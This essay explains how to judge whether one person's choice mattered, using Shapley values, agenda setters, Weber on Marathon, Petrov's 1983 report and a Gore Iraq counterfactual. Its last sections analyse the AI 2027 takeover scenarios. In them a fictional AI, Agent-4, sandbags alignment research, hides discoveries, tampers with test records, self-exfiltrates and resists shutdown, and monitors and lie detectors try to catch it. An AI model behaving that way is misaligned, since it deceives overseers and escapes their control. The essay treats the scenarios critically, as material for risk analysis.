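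Suppose two founders build a company worth $10 million, and neither would have started it alone. Each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of $10 million, because there would be no company if only that founder had stayed out. But it would be a mistake to add the two figures and treat the sum, $20 million, as the value of the company.

Counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. As with the two shooters, neither made a difference alone, so neither gets any counterfactual credit.

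Sempere prefers the *Shapley value*, of which the Shapley–Shubik index is a special case. The Shapley value is the average of what a person adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. In the founders' case, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10 million. Each is second in half the orderings, so each gets $5 million. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. The shares always sum to the total, and people who contribute in the same way get equal shares.

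For the 6–4 vote, the Shapley value gives each of the six supporters 1/6 of the credit or blame for the project's continuing, whether it takes six votes to continue or six to stop. (The calculation counts a missing supporter as a vote to stop.) Counterfactual credit gives each supporter full credit if continuing takes six votes, and none if stopping does. For a committee handing out praise or prize money afterwards, the Shapley value seems fairer, because members still get a share when there were more supporters than needed.

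Each participant's share of the credit depends on who counts as one participant. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its ten million people, and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as a single participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of the extra 500,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten agencies, all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though it did the same work.

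Sempere also recommends using the Shapley value to choose what to do. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two separate projects each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both give to the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, more than the 10 available from a separate project. But together they produce only 15 units, when they could have produced 20 by funding the separate projects. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

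This works while both are still deciding. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice produces 15 units by completing it and only 10 by doing anything else. If she went by her Shapley value of 7.5, she would choose the worse result. She could fix the calculation by treating Bob's payment as settled, but then she would be the only participant, and her Shapley value would be the same as her counterfactual impact.

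Someone choosing what to do should therefore compare what would happen under each of her options, regardless of how the credit would later be divided. If she and others can still agree on a plan, they should compare the plans they could carry out together in the same way. For Alice and Bob, that means comparing 15 with 20, which gives the right answer without dividing the credit into shares.

### Who chooses the question and the default?

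The person who writes the default rule can have far more leverage than any voter. Suppose ten members vote by tossing coins, and eight votes are needed to depart from the default. The project continues about 95% of the time if the default is to continue, and about 5% of the time if the default is to stop. The rule-writer therefore has leverage of 0.89, while each member has only a 7% chance of casting a decisive vote. With a threshold of six, the default matters only in a tie, and the rule-writer has the same leverage as a member, about 0.25.

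Whoever chooses the proposal can also exploit the default. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which an *agenda setter*, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a majority rejects it, a default budget takes effect.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the default is $6 million, she will accept anything up to $14 million. If the default is nothing, she will accept up to $20 million, because closing the schools would be just as bad for her. If the default is $10 million or more, the superintendent can't win any increase. He doesn't need a vote to influence the budget, and he can get more from the voters when the default is worse for them.

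Romer and Rosenthal apply the same reasoning to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve in a referendum, even though the best size of bridge under a standard cost-benefit analysis is the same in each case. They warn that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget afresh, could backfire by making the default worse.

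A policy change in Oregon tested the theory. Before 1987, school districts there often faced a default budget of zero or close to it if voters rejected the proposed one. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

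A setter who can make several proposals in turn may be more powerful still. In an example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, a setter and three voters rank four policies as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
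| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

All three voters prefer the default, *z*, to *w*, the setter's favourite. The setter can still get *w* in three rounds of voting by proposing *y*, then *x*, then *w*. Each proposal beats the policy before it by two votes to one.

The voters know that if they reject *y* in the first round, the setter can use the two remaining rounds to get *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y*. Both would rather keep *z*, but they can't, because voters 2 and 3 would replace it with *y* in the last round.

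Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the setter gets her favourite policy, whatever the initial default, if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. They show that this condition usually holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, or when the setter can attach payments to her proposals. The setter is much weaker in other models, where the voters can reopen the question indefinitely, so she has a reason to invent a deadline.

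If a committee can only continue or stop a project and a majority prefers stopping, the chair cannot change the outcome by ordering the votes, because that majority will vote to stop in the final round. To keep the project going, she has to add options, such as continuing on a smaller budget or with outside monitoring, and find a sequence in which each step wins enough votes.

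## How do historians test whether one person's choice mattered?

Historians have to judge how ministers, generals and crowds would have responded if the person had chosen differently, because they rarely have anything like a committee's rules, which show which members could have changed a vote.

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, Fred Greenstein (1967) divided the problem into two questions. The first, which he called *action dispensability*, is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's action. The second, *actor dispensability*, is whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing.

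An action can be indispensable even when the person who took it is not. Suppose a lighthouse keeper lights the lamp on a stormy night and a ship steers clear of the rocks. Without the lamp the ship would have sunk, so his action was indispensable. But any other keeper would have lit it too, so it made no difference that he was the one on duty. Greenstein added that, strictly, only the actor's personal characteristics are dispensable in such a case, since somebody still has to light the lamp.

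The keeper is still pivotal. Actor dispensability concerns *replaceability*, or how likely it is that someone else in a person's place would have done much the same thing. It matters more to whoever appoints the keepers, or to anyone wondering what difference an election made.

Occasionally one ruler succeeds another in the middle of a crisis, which gives historians a glimpse of the answer. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, recount how France, Austria and Russia had almost beaten Prussia by January 1762. Then Empress Elizabeth of Russia, who hated Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and immediately made peace and ordered the Russian armies home. Frederick held off his remaining enemies and kept his kingdom intact. Peter had the same army as Elizabeth and the same chance of victory, so Russia's policy clearly depended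 on who was on the throne. (Economists have made statistical comparisons of this kind across many countries.)

### When individuals matter more

Greenstein thought that one person's action is more likely to change the outcome if the situation is open to restructuring, the person is well placed within it, and she has unusual strengths or weaknesses. He warned that it would be circular to use the fact that someone transformed a situation as evidence that it was open to change. He also pointed out that skilled people alter their surroundings over time. A party leader may have few options on the day of a decision because of alliances she built ten years earlier, so looking only at that day would understate her influence.

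Personal differences matter more when it isn't obvious what to do. Stephen Benedict Dyson, a political scientist who draws on Greenstein, argues that leaders are more or less interchangeable in routine business and in emergencies so plain that everybody reacts alike, as people do when the room is on fire. Between these extremes, leaders have several reasonable options and will often choose differently. Byman and Pollack expect personalities to matter more when one leader holds most of the power, when institutions are in conflict, or when a great deal is changing at once.

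These are only tendencies. An all-powerful ruler in a time of upheaval may still give an order that any plausible rival would have given.

### Weber on Marathon

In the early 1900s, the German sociologist Max Weber worked out what historians are claiming when they call an event decisive. He was replying to Eduard Meyer, a historian of the ancient world who thought it pointless to ask what would have happened otherwise. Weber pointed out that Meyer answered such questions himself. For instance, Meyer thought it irrelevant who had fired the two shots that set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, because even without them, any accident would have started the conflict.

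Meyer's account of the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC, relied on a similar claim. He believed that if the Persians had won, priests and oracles would have dominated Greek culture, because the Persians liked to rule through local religions. Greek drama, history-writing and free inquiry would not have flourished as they did.

Weber described the reasoning behind this in steps. The historian breaks the situation into parts and imagines one of them changed. She then uses general knowledge of how people behave to work out what the altered situation could have produced. If it could have produced a different result, that result was *objectively possible*. When Meyer said that rule by priests was possible in Greece, he meant that forces capable of bringing it about already existed there. Weber distinguished this sense of the word from the one people use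 when they say a train has "possibly" left the station because they don't know whether it has.

Possibility comes in degrees. Weber called a set of conditions an *adequate* cause of a result if it would have led to that result in most of the circumstances that might have accompanied it. In his dice example, a loaded die tends to show one number however you throw it, so the loading is an adequate cause of that number coming up. With a fair die, the exact movement of your hand also determines the number, but no general rule connects the two, so Weber called this *chance* causation.

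If Meyer was right about Berlin, the social and political conditions of 1848 were an adequate cause of the revolution, and neither shot had much effect on whether it happened. Weber noted that the shots might still have affected when the fighting began, and that a later start might have led to a different outcome. He thought historians could claim that a Persian victory at Marathon would have favoured a different Greek culture, but not that it must have produced one. He believed they could compare such judgments, but not put numbers on them.

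A what-if like this is only as reliable as the general knowledge behind it, and Meyer's is now outdated. Book and Sword's *Max Weber vs. Eduard Meyer on Marathon* (2021) objects that ancient kings and temples had far less power than Europeans attributed to an Ottoman sultan or a Chinese emperor. Self-governing communities also appear throughout world history, as does systematic thought, such as Pāṇini's Sanskrit grammar and the mathematical astronomy of scribes who wrote on clay tablets. The objection doesn't undermine Weber's logic, but it makes the battle look less important than Meyer thought.

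### Small changes and large ones

In *Historical contingency*, Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) defined contingency by how sensitive an outcome is to its initial conditions. An outcome is highly contingent if slightly different conditions would have led to something else, and close to necessary if it would have happened despite most changes to them. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, while one released on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side.

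Every movement of both marbles has a cause, so on this definition an event can be contingent without being uncaused or random, and it can be necessary even if human choices helped cause it. Historians can apply the definition without settling whether people have free will. As with leverage, whether an event counts as contingent depends on how they describe the outcome, a point Ben-Menahem discussed in a later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009).

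When a small change could have altered an outcome, many people had leverage over it, not just one pivotal person, and most of them didn't know it. If Prussia's survival depended on whether Elizabeth lived a few more weeks, it may also have depended on her doctors and her cooks.

In *The Hero in History* (1943), Sidney Hook called a person *eventful* if events would have gone very differently without their actions. An *event-making* person has that effect because of outstanding intelligence, will or character. Hook's example of a merely eventful person was the Dutch boy of legend who saved a town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke, which almost any passer-by could have done.

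The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), a review of the book, gives three more examples. Columbus had heroic qualities, but Europeans would have reached America without him. Emperor Constantine changed history by converting to Christianity, although the reviewer found nothing heroic in him. Lenin was event-making because he overcame his own comrades' opposition to the October Revolution, which would not have happened without him. Hook thought the February 1917 revolution, by contrast, was inevitable.

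Hook's categories don't exactly match Greenstein's questions. It mattered a great deal that Constantine was in power, because another emperor might well have stayed pagan, yet Constantine was not a hero in Hook's sense. A voting index would not have shown Lenin's influence, because the Bolshevik Central Committee voted ten to two for an uprising and the result would have been the same if he had voted against it. He influenced the result by spending months persuading the others.

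The philosopher Isaiah Berlin proposed a related test, in which a great man is someone who makes something happen that had seemed highly improbable. Engelsberg Ideas' *The importance of the individual in history* (2020) applies this test to Winston Churchill, since in 1940 it seemed improbable that Britain would fight on. But the essay also says Churchill had detected the British people's underlying wish not to give in to Hitler. If that wish was already there, continued resistance was less improbable than it looked.

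Greenstein suggested imagining how the other people available would have acted. In May 1940 the main alternative to Churchill as prime minister was Lord Halifax, who later that month wanted to explore peace terms through Italy. That comparison is better evidence of Churchill's importance than the general feeling that Britain's position was hopeless.

### Rules for changing the past

Many historians distrust historical what-ifs, which E. H. Carr dismissed as a parlour game. Maar (2014) defends them only as a way to weigh how much an event mattered as a cause. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out standards for them in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and Richard Ned Lebow developed these standards further in *Forbidden Fruit* (2010).

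One standard is the *minimal rewrite*, which means changing as little as possible of what came before. Letting an empress live a few weeks longer is a small change, but giving an eighteenth-century Prussian army machine guns would also require changing Prussia's industry and much else. The rule has the same purpose as Lewis's practice of holding history fixed up to the moment of choice.

The changed fact must also be consistent with everything else the historian assumes. Dyson wonders how Richard Nixon would have handled the Cuban Missile Crisis if a few votes had gone the other way in 1960. That change is small, but a President Nixon might have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba the next year. To put Nixon in charge of the crisis, we have to explain why his first 21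 months in office would still have led to it.

Long chains of consequences deserve particular suspicion. Cass Sunstein's review of *Altered Pasts*, a book on counterfactual history, mentions a 1931 essay by Churchill about a world in which the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won the battle of Gettysburg. In his story, this leads to an alliance of English-speaking peoples that prevents the First World War. If a story has just six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all six happening is about 26% (0.8⁶).

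Finally, the historian has to ask whether later events would have returned history to its course, which Lebow discusses as *second-order counterfactuals*. Peter III's wife Catherine, who soon overthrew him, could have sent the armies back against Frederick, and Elizabeth's death might then have done little more than interrupt the war. She did not, and Byman and Pollack report that Frederick's enemies never regained their advantage.

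The claim that nothing would have changed is also a what-if, so the same standards apply to it. It sounds more cautious partly because outcomes tend to look inevitable in hindsight. Byman and Pollack quote a biographer of Frederick who remarked that if Elizabeth had lived a little longer, historians would now be explaining why Prussia's collapse was "inevitable".

### Stanislav Petrov's report

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

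Petrov's job was to report, and he could not have launched a missile. The decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the heads of the armed forces. Newspapers have often called Petrov the man who saved the world, but like the nurse who warned the surgeon, he could be pivotal only through somebody else's decision.

The minimal rewrite is easy here. Petrov reports an attack, and everything before that stays the same. The question is then whether his superiors would have launched.

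They would probably have waited. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles later in their flight, would have found nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country could even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also argued that a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch. A similar false alarm occurred in the United States in November 1979, when a training tape made the screens at the North American air defence headquarters show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

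The reasons for worry come mostly from the time and place. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were dreadful. Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack, and Andropov was gravely ill. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and radars could have detected them only in the second half of that time, leaving very few minutes for a decision. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought that the whole Soviet system was set up to expect an attack and retaliate quickly. The Russian statement came from a government with an interest in making its arsenal look safe. A rule requiring confirmation shows what officers should have done, but frightened officers may not have followed it.

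Suppose there was a 90% chance that an attack report would have reached the leaders in time, and a 3% chance that they would then have launched before the radars could correct it. If a report of a false alarm made a launch practically impossible, Petrov's choice had leverage of 0.027 over nuclear war. If the chance of a hasty launch was 30% instead, his leverage was 0.27. The evidence favours the lower end, but historians can't derive an exact figure from it or repeat that night to find one.

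Even the lower figure would make his choice one of the most important of the century. If a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, reducing its probability by 0.027 saves an average of 2.7 million lives. We can admire his choice without believing that the world would certainly have ended if he had said something else on the telephone.

Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders, and that they would have raised the alarm. This is one man's opinion, given many years after the event. If he was right, the report would have been different without him, but the likelihood of war would still have depended on how his superiors responded to it.

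### President Gore and the Iraq war

George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. It is hard to think of a smaller change to history that would have produced a different president. Frank Harvey, a Canadian political scientist, argued in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too, though most people who imagine a Gore presidency conclude that he would not have.

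Harvey disputed the view that Bush and a small group of neoconservative advisers caused the war. He began with Gore's record. Gore was one of only ten Democratic senators who voted to authorise the Gulf War in 1991. As vice-president, he belonged to an administration that bombed Iraq in 1998 and signed a law making the removal of Saddam Hussein official American policy. His running mate, Joe Lieberman, was a leading supporter of strong action against Iraq. In February 2002, Gore said that a "final reckoning" with the Iraqi government should be on the table.

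Harvey then considered the pressures on any president after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors had been absent since 1998. The obvious policy was to demand their return and threaten force to get it. Bush did this at the United Nations in autumn 2002 on the advice of his more moderate colleagues, while his vice-president, Dick Cheney, publicly doubted that inspections would help. A Gore administration would have found the same policy attractive. Once a president had sent a large army to make the threat credible, backing down without full Iraqi cooperation would have been damaging. Saddam would also have made the same mistakes, including keeping his enemies guessing about weapons he no longer had.

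An obvious reply is that Gore opposed the war. In a speech in San Francisco in September 2002, he warned that Bush's course could damage the fight against terrorism and drive away allies. Harvey reads the speech as an objection to Bush's timing and methods, since Gore still described Saddam as a serious threat and supported working through the United Nations. That reading fits parts of the speech, but Gore's criticism of Bush for acting too quickly and alone is some evidence that he would have moved more slowly and with more allies.

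Critics also question Harvey's assumptions about the world Gore would have faced. In October 2002 the Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23, with more than half of the Democrats in favour. Harvey takes such support as evidence of pressures that Gore would have felt too. But those senators were voting on Bush's request, after his administration had argued for months for confronting Iraq, and a Gore administration might not have done so. Using the vote as evidence about a Gore presidency breaks the consistency rule, unless Harvey can show that the support would have existed without Bush.

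The start of the process is also a problem for Harvey's argument. Bush asked for an updated Iraq war plan in November 2001, while American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had been urging an attack on Iraq since the week of the September attacks. Harvey can answer that Bush turned Wolfowitz down at first, which suggests that the neoconservatives were not in control. But they kept raising the option with the president, and Gore would have appointed other people.

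To fight the same war, Gore would have had to make Iraq a priority after Afghanistan, threaten force through the United Nations, send an army, and then invade instead of giving the inspectors more time. If each step was 80% likely given the previous ones, the chance of all four is 41%. The total chance of war would be somewhat higher, because it might also have begun in another way, such as a clash over the no-fly zones that American aircraft were patrolling in Iraq.

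The last step looks the weakest. On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining tasks would take months, not years. Bush invaded less than two weeks later without the council's approval. Gore's emphasis on allies suggests that he would have been more willing to wait, and with more time the inspectors might have reported that they could find no weapons.

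Harvey makes a good case that a serious confrontation with Iraq did not depend on Bush. His case that the March 2003 invasion would have happened without Bush is much weaker. The case for a war with Iraq at some time before 2009 is somewhere between the two. People who argue over whether Gore "would have gone to war" are sometimes arguing about different outcomes.

A president, like the lighthouse keeper, can be both replaceable and pivotal. Harvey's claim is about actor dispensability. If it is correct, replacing Bush with Gore would have made little difference. Bush's own decision could still matter, because the invasion would not have happened that March if he had given Blix more months for inspections.

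### Where the evidence runs out

In both cases, records can show who had the authority to act, who else might have held the post, and how much time there was. They can also rule out some stories, such as one in which Petrov launches the missiles himself. If a newly opened archive showed how Soviet commanders had practised responding to a satellite alarm, that would be a good reason to revise the 3%.

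It's much harder to find evidence of how a particular person would have reacted to a situation he never faced. Gore's votes and speeches help, but he made them as a senator, vice-president and private citizen. No document can show what he would have done as president in March 2003, with an army waiting in Kuwait and inspectors asking for more time.

Politics can easily fill that gap. Engelsberg Ideas suggests that we tend to call an event inevitable when it confirms our political views and avoidable when it conflicts with them. To guard against this, both sides can write down a probability for each step before discussing the conclusion. Someone who gives Gore an 80% chance of sending an army and a 30% chance of refusing to wait can then see that she disagrees with Harvey mostly about whether Gore would have waited, and look for evidence on that.

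## Do the decisions at which AI takeover scenarios branch determine how they end?

Nobody can rerun March 2003 with a different president, but scenario writers can do something similar on paper by telling a story up to a decision and then continuing it both ways. They also choose everything else that happens in each version, so the conclusion readers naturally draw, that the decision made the difference between the endings, needs checking.

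The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, a committee votes in October 2027 on whether the company OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, an AI system that may be working against the company. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems kill humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people survive and grow more prosperous.

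### How the question reaches the committee

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking at roughly 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning that training has left it with goals its developers did not intend. Its next job is to design a successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

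Agent-3, an older system that tests Agent-4, finds the first clue. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some tasks in alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals. Noise would normally make them worse, so Agent-4 has probably been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Agent-4 had expected such a test and had done some unrelated tasks badly too, to hide the pattern, but it guessed wrong about which tasks would serve as the comparison. OpenBrain also has probes, which detect particular kinds of activity inside a model. These keep signalling that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover, but they give false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about those subjects for its work anyway.

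The researchers therefore have warning signs but no proof, and they might not have had even the warning signs. AI 2027 says in a note that it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, since Agent-4 is superhuman at the relevant skills and it is unclear how hard a leading company would look. In that case, a committee would have had nothing to vote on.

The alignment researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's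 growing power, extends its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, also published a short summary in which the researchers discover before the leak that their AI has been lying about its research. In the full story, they establish this only after the vote to slow down. Anyone who reads just the summary will think the committee had stronger evidence than it did, and will probably overestimate how likely the committee was to vote for slowing down.

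### Pivotal people without a vote

If the outcome is defined as a committee voting on Agent-4 in October 2027, the whistleblower was pivotal. OpenBrain's leaders had already heard the safety team's case and were carrying on anyway. The White House might have imposed some oversight later, but it did so that month because of the leak.

How pivotal the whistleblower was depends on who else might have leaked the memo. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to its secret work. If each of the other nine had an independent 10% chance of going to the press, there was a 61% chance of a leak without the whistleblower, whose leverage over whether the memo leaked was therefore 0.39. A few months earlier, the company had sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they would become whistleblowers. This made a leak less likely, but it also made each remaining potential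 whistleblower harder to replace.

OpenBrain's other employees affected the vote too, perhaps without meaning to. The White House considered replacing the chief executive with someone it trusted, but backed off after intense staff protests. The chief executive then pretended to be neutral and offered the committee a compromise under which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain carried on at almost full speed. He gave worried members a way to continue, like the agenda setters who add options to win a vote. A new chief executive might have proposed freezing Agent-4 for a month instead.

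*AI 2027* never identifies the two members who switch sides between the endings. The slowdown ending attributes the vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public is just as angry and the White House just as frightened before the story divides. A historian following the minimal rewrite rule would look for something small that could have changed two minds, such as a clearer briefing from the researchers.

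The leak is the same act in both endings, but its consequences differ. In the race ending, it leads to a committee that approves what the company was already doing, so humanity would presumably have died without the leak too. In the slowdown ending, it helps save everyone. The whistleblower's leverage at the time of the leak is the same in both endings, because it depends on all the ways the committee might vote.

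### What else changes after the vote

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to send each other messages people can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and asks each the same questions about its earlier research. The versions can't agree on a story, so they contradict each other. With the help of a new lie detector, the team finds that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and has been hiding its discoveries so that it can use them to control Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

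The company then trains Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting. The switch slows the company down. Agent-4 could make AI research go 70 times faster than humans alone, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, and DeepCent catches up.

To recover the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to merge the country's leading AI projects. Five trailing companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Their chief executives accept nominal payments and don't sue, in return for places in the new project. If they had resisted, according to an earlier note, the merger would have been "a huge political and legal nightmare". By January 2028, researchers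 have used what they learned from Safer-1 to train Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

OpenBrain stopped relying on Agent-4 because of the vote, but a committee that voted to continue could still have hired outside researchers to question frozen copies, and it could have supported the merger. White House officials had planned in August to seize the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead came under threat. So the two endings differ in several decisions, and comparing them can't show how much any one mattered.

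In the race ending, people make further important decisions after the committee's vote. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by his researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans support negotiations. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them. The scenario describes the following month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The committee's vote therefore left about two months for someone to reverse course. If the President had accepted the Chinese offer, readers might regard his answer as the turning point.

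Even in the good ending, the slowdown, the Oversight Committee controls the strongest AI in the world. The AI Futures Project calls this part of the story a committee takeover in its summary. According to an appendix, the members could plausibly either give up their power eventually or use it to end democracy. The two endings are opposites in whether humanity survives, but the slowdown ending doesn't settle whether ordinary citizens keep any say over their government.

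### An illustrative estimate

Invented numbers can show how the vote's effect depends on what follows. Let the good outcome be that no AI system has taken power from humanity by the end of 2030. After a vote to slow down, suppose that three things have to go right:

- The committee keeps to its decision and allows a serious investigation (0.8).
- The investigators find proof and shut Agent-4 down before it does anything irreversible (0.5, if the first step succeeds).
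- OpenBrain then builds an AI system with the intended goals before a misaligned rival takes over (0.4, if the first two succeed).

The chance of all three is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

Suppose that after a vote to continue there is a 20% chance that the President accepts China's offer, and a 20% chance that the resulting pause leads to the good outcome. The probability of the good outcome after that vote is then 0.04, and the vote's leverage is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Treating the two endings as certain consequences of the two votes would give a leverage of 1.

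The result depends most on how hard alignment is. Slowing down achieves little if OpenBrain would almost certainly fail in the third step, or if Agent-4's successors would probably have turned out well anyway. The vote matters most when alignment is too hard to solve in a race but possible with a few more months.

Even if a single member has the coin-toss model's 25% chance of casting the deciding vote, that member's leverage over the good outcome is only 0.03 (0.25 × 0.12). If the chance that OpenBrain would slow down rose from 10% to 50% because of the leak, the leak's leverage is 0.048 (0.4 × 0.12), more than any voter's.

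To find the vote's leverage, we have to compare what happens when the same committee votes each way. In the slowdown ending, the committee is the same except that two members have changed their minds, and the faction that wanted to go faster is still strong. Any extra authority the vote gives the safety team is part of the vote's leverage. Someone might object that the steps belong together, because a committee cautious enough to slow down would also hire outside experts and stand firm. That would make the vote good evidence of how the committee will act later, but the members were already cautious before they voted, so their caution doesn't add to the vote's leverage.

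### Writing towards a good ending

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then went back to the branch point and wrote the slowdown ending, choosing the events that seemed most likely to leave humans in control. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position.

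The race ending is therefore a guess about what would follow a vote to continue, while the slowdown ending is a guess about how events would have gone, assuming they went well. The slowdown ending is a bit like the biography of a lottery winner, which has to begin with her buying a ticket even though most people who buy one don't win.

AI 2027 warns in an appendix that its slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and that it depends partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". In that ending, Safer-2 arrives three months after the vote. In a later interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo ridiculed the idea that anyone could solve alignment in three months and said that it would probably take more than a year (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

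They also say they were forecasting, not recommending. They think slowing down was better than racing but disagree with many of the other choices in both endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events they describe never happen.

There is still a good case for writing a branch, because readers can dispute its details. If AI 2027 had said only that a superhuman AI would find some way to win, nobody could have disagreed with what it says about the Defense Production Act or the questioning of frozen copies. Many other branches were explored while it was being written, and it invites critics to write their own version from the point where the story first seems wrong. A vote also makes it obvious that somebody will have to choose, which readers can easily miss in a forecast made of trends and dates.

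The branch also reflects a prediction about who will have power. In its summary, the AI Futures Project expects a small group of company leaders and officials to make pivotal decisions with little oversight, partly because the public will be months behind on what the best systems can do. It adds that the people deciding whether to race or slow down would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Congress and the courts would be too slow and poorly informed to stop the AI project, and Congress might be too divided or deferential to the President.

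If they are right, the vote deserves attention even if its leverage is only 0.12. Cutting the risk of losing humanity by 12 percentage points would be a great deal for ten people to achieve in a meeting. But it would be a mistake to expect the rest of the slowdown ending to follow from the right vote.

### A shutdown that comes too late

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tests the branch by changing two of its assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when it expects to be shut down.

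This time the public is alarmed before the memo leaks. NeuroMorph has rushed a system to market, and a hospital network uses it to update the software that dispenses medicines. The system removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. So when the memo appears in October, the government reacts more forcefully. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its records and the results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

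By then it's too late. Agent-4 helps to run OpenBrain's security, and earlier that month it let Chinese hackers steal a complete copy of itself. In China it allies with DeepCent's system, which is also misaligned. Before the Chinese freeze their copies, it sends others to computers around the world, and in November it releases itself on the internet for any government to use, which more than a dozen do. After weeks of threats and an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, the AI systems on both sides negotiate a settlement that gives three-quarters of space to the misaligned ones and leaves Earth to humanity.

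If the outcome is "Agent-4 no longer exists anywhere", the President's order could do almost nothing to bring it about by the time he gave it. The same order in September, before the theft, might have made that outcome much more likely. Kokotajlo accepts that the original slowdown ending is flawed here because Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down without a fight, and he thinks it would realistically have found some way to resist. That is a reason to lower the 0.5 for the second step in the illustrative estimate.

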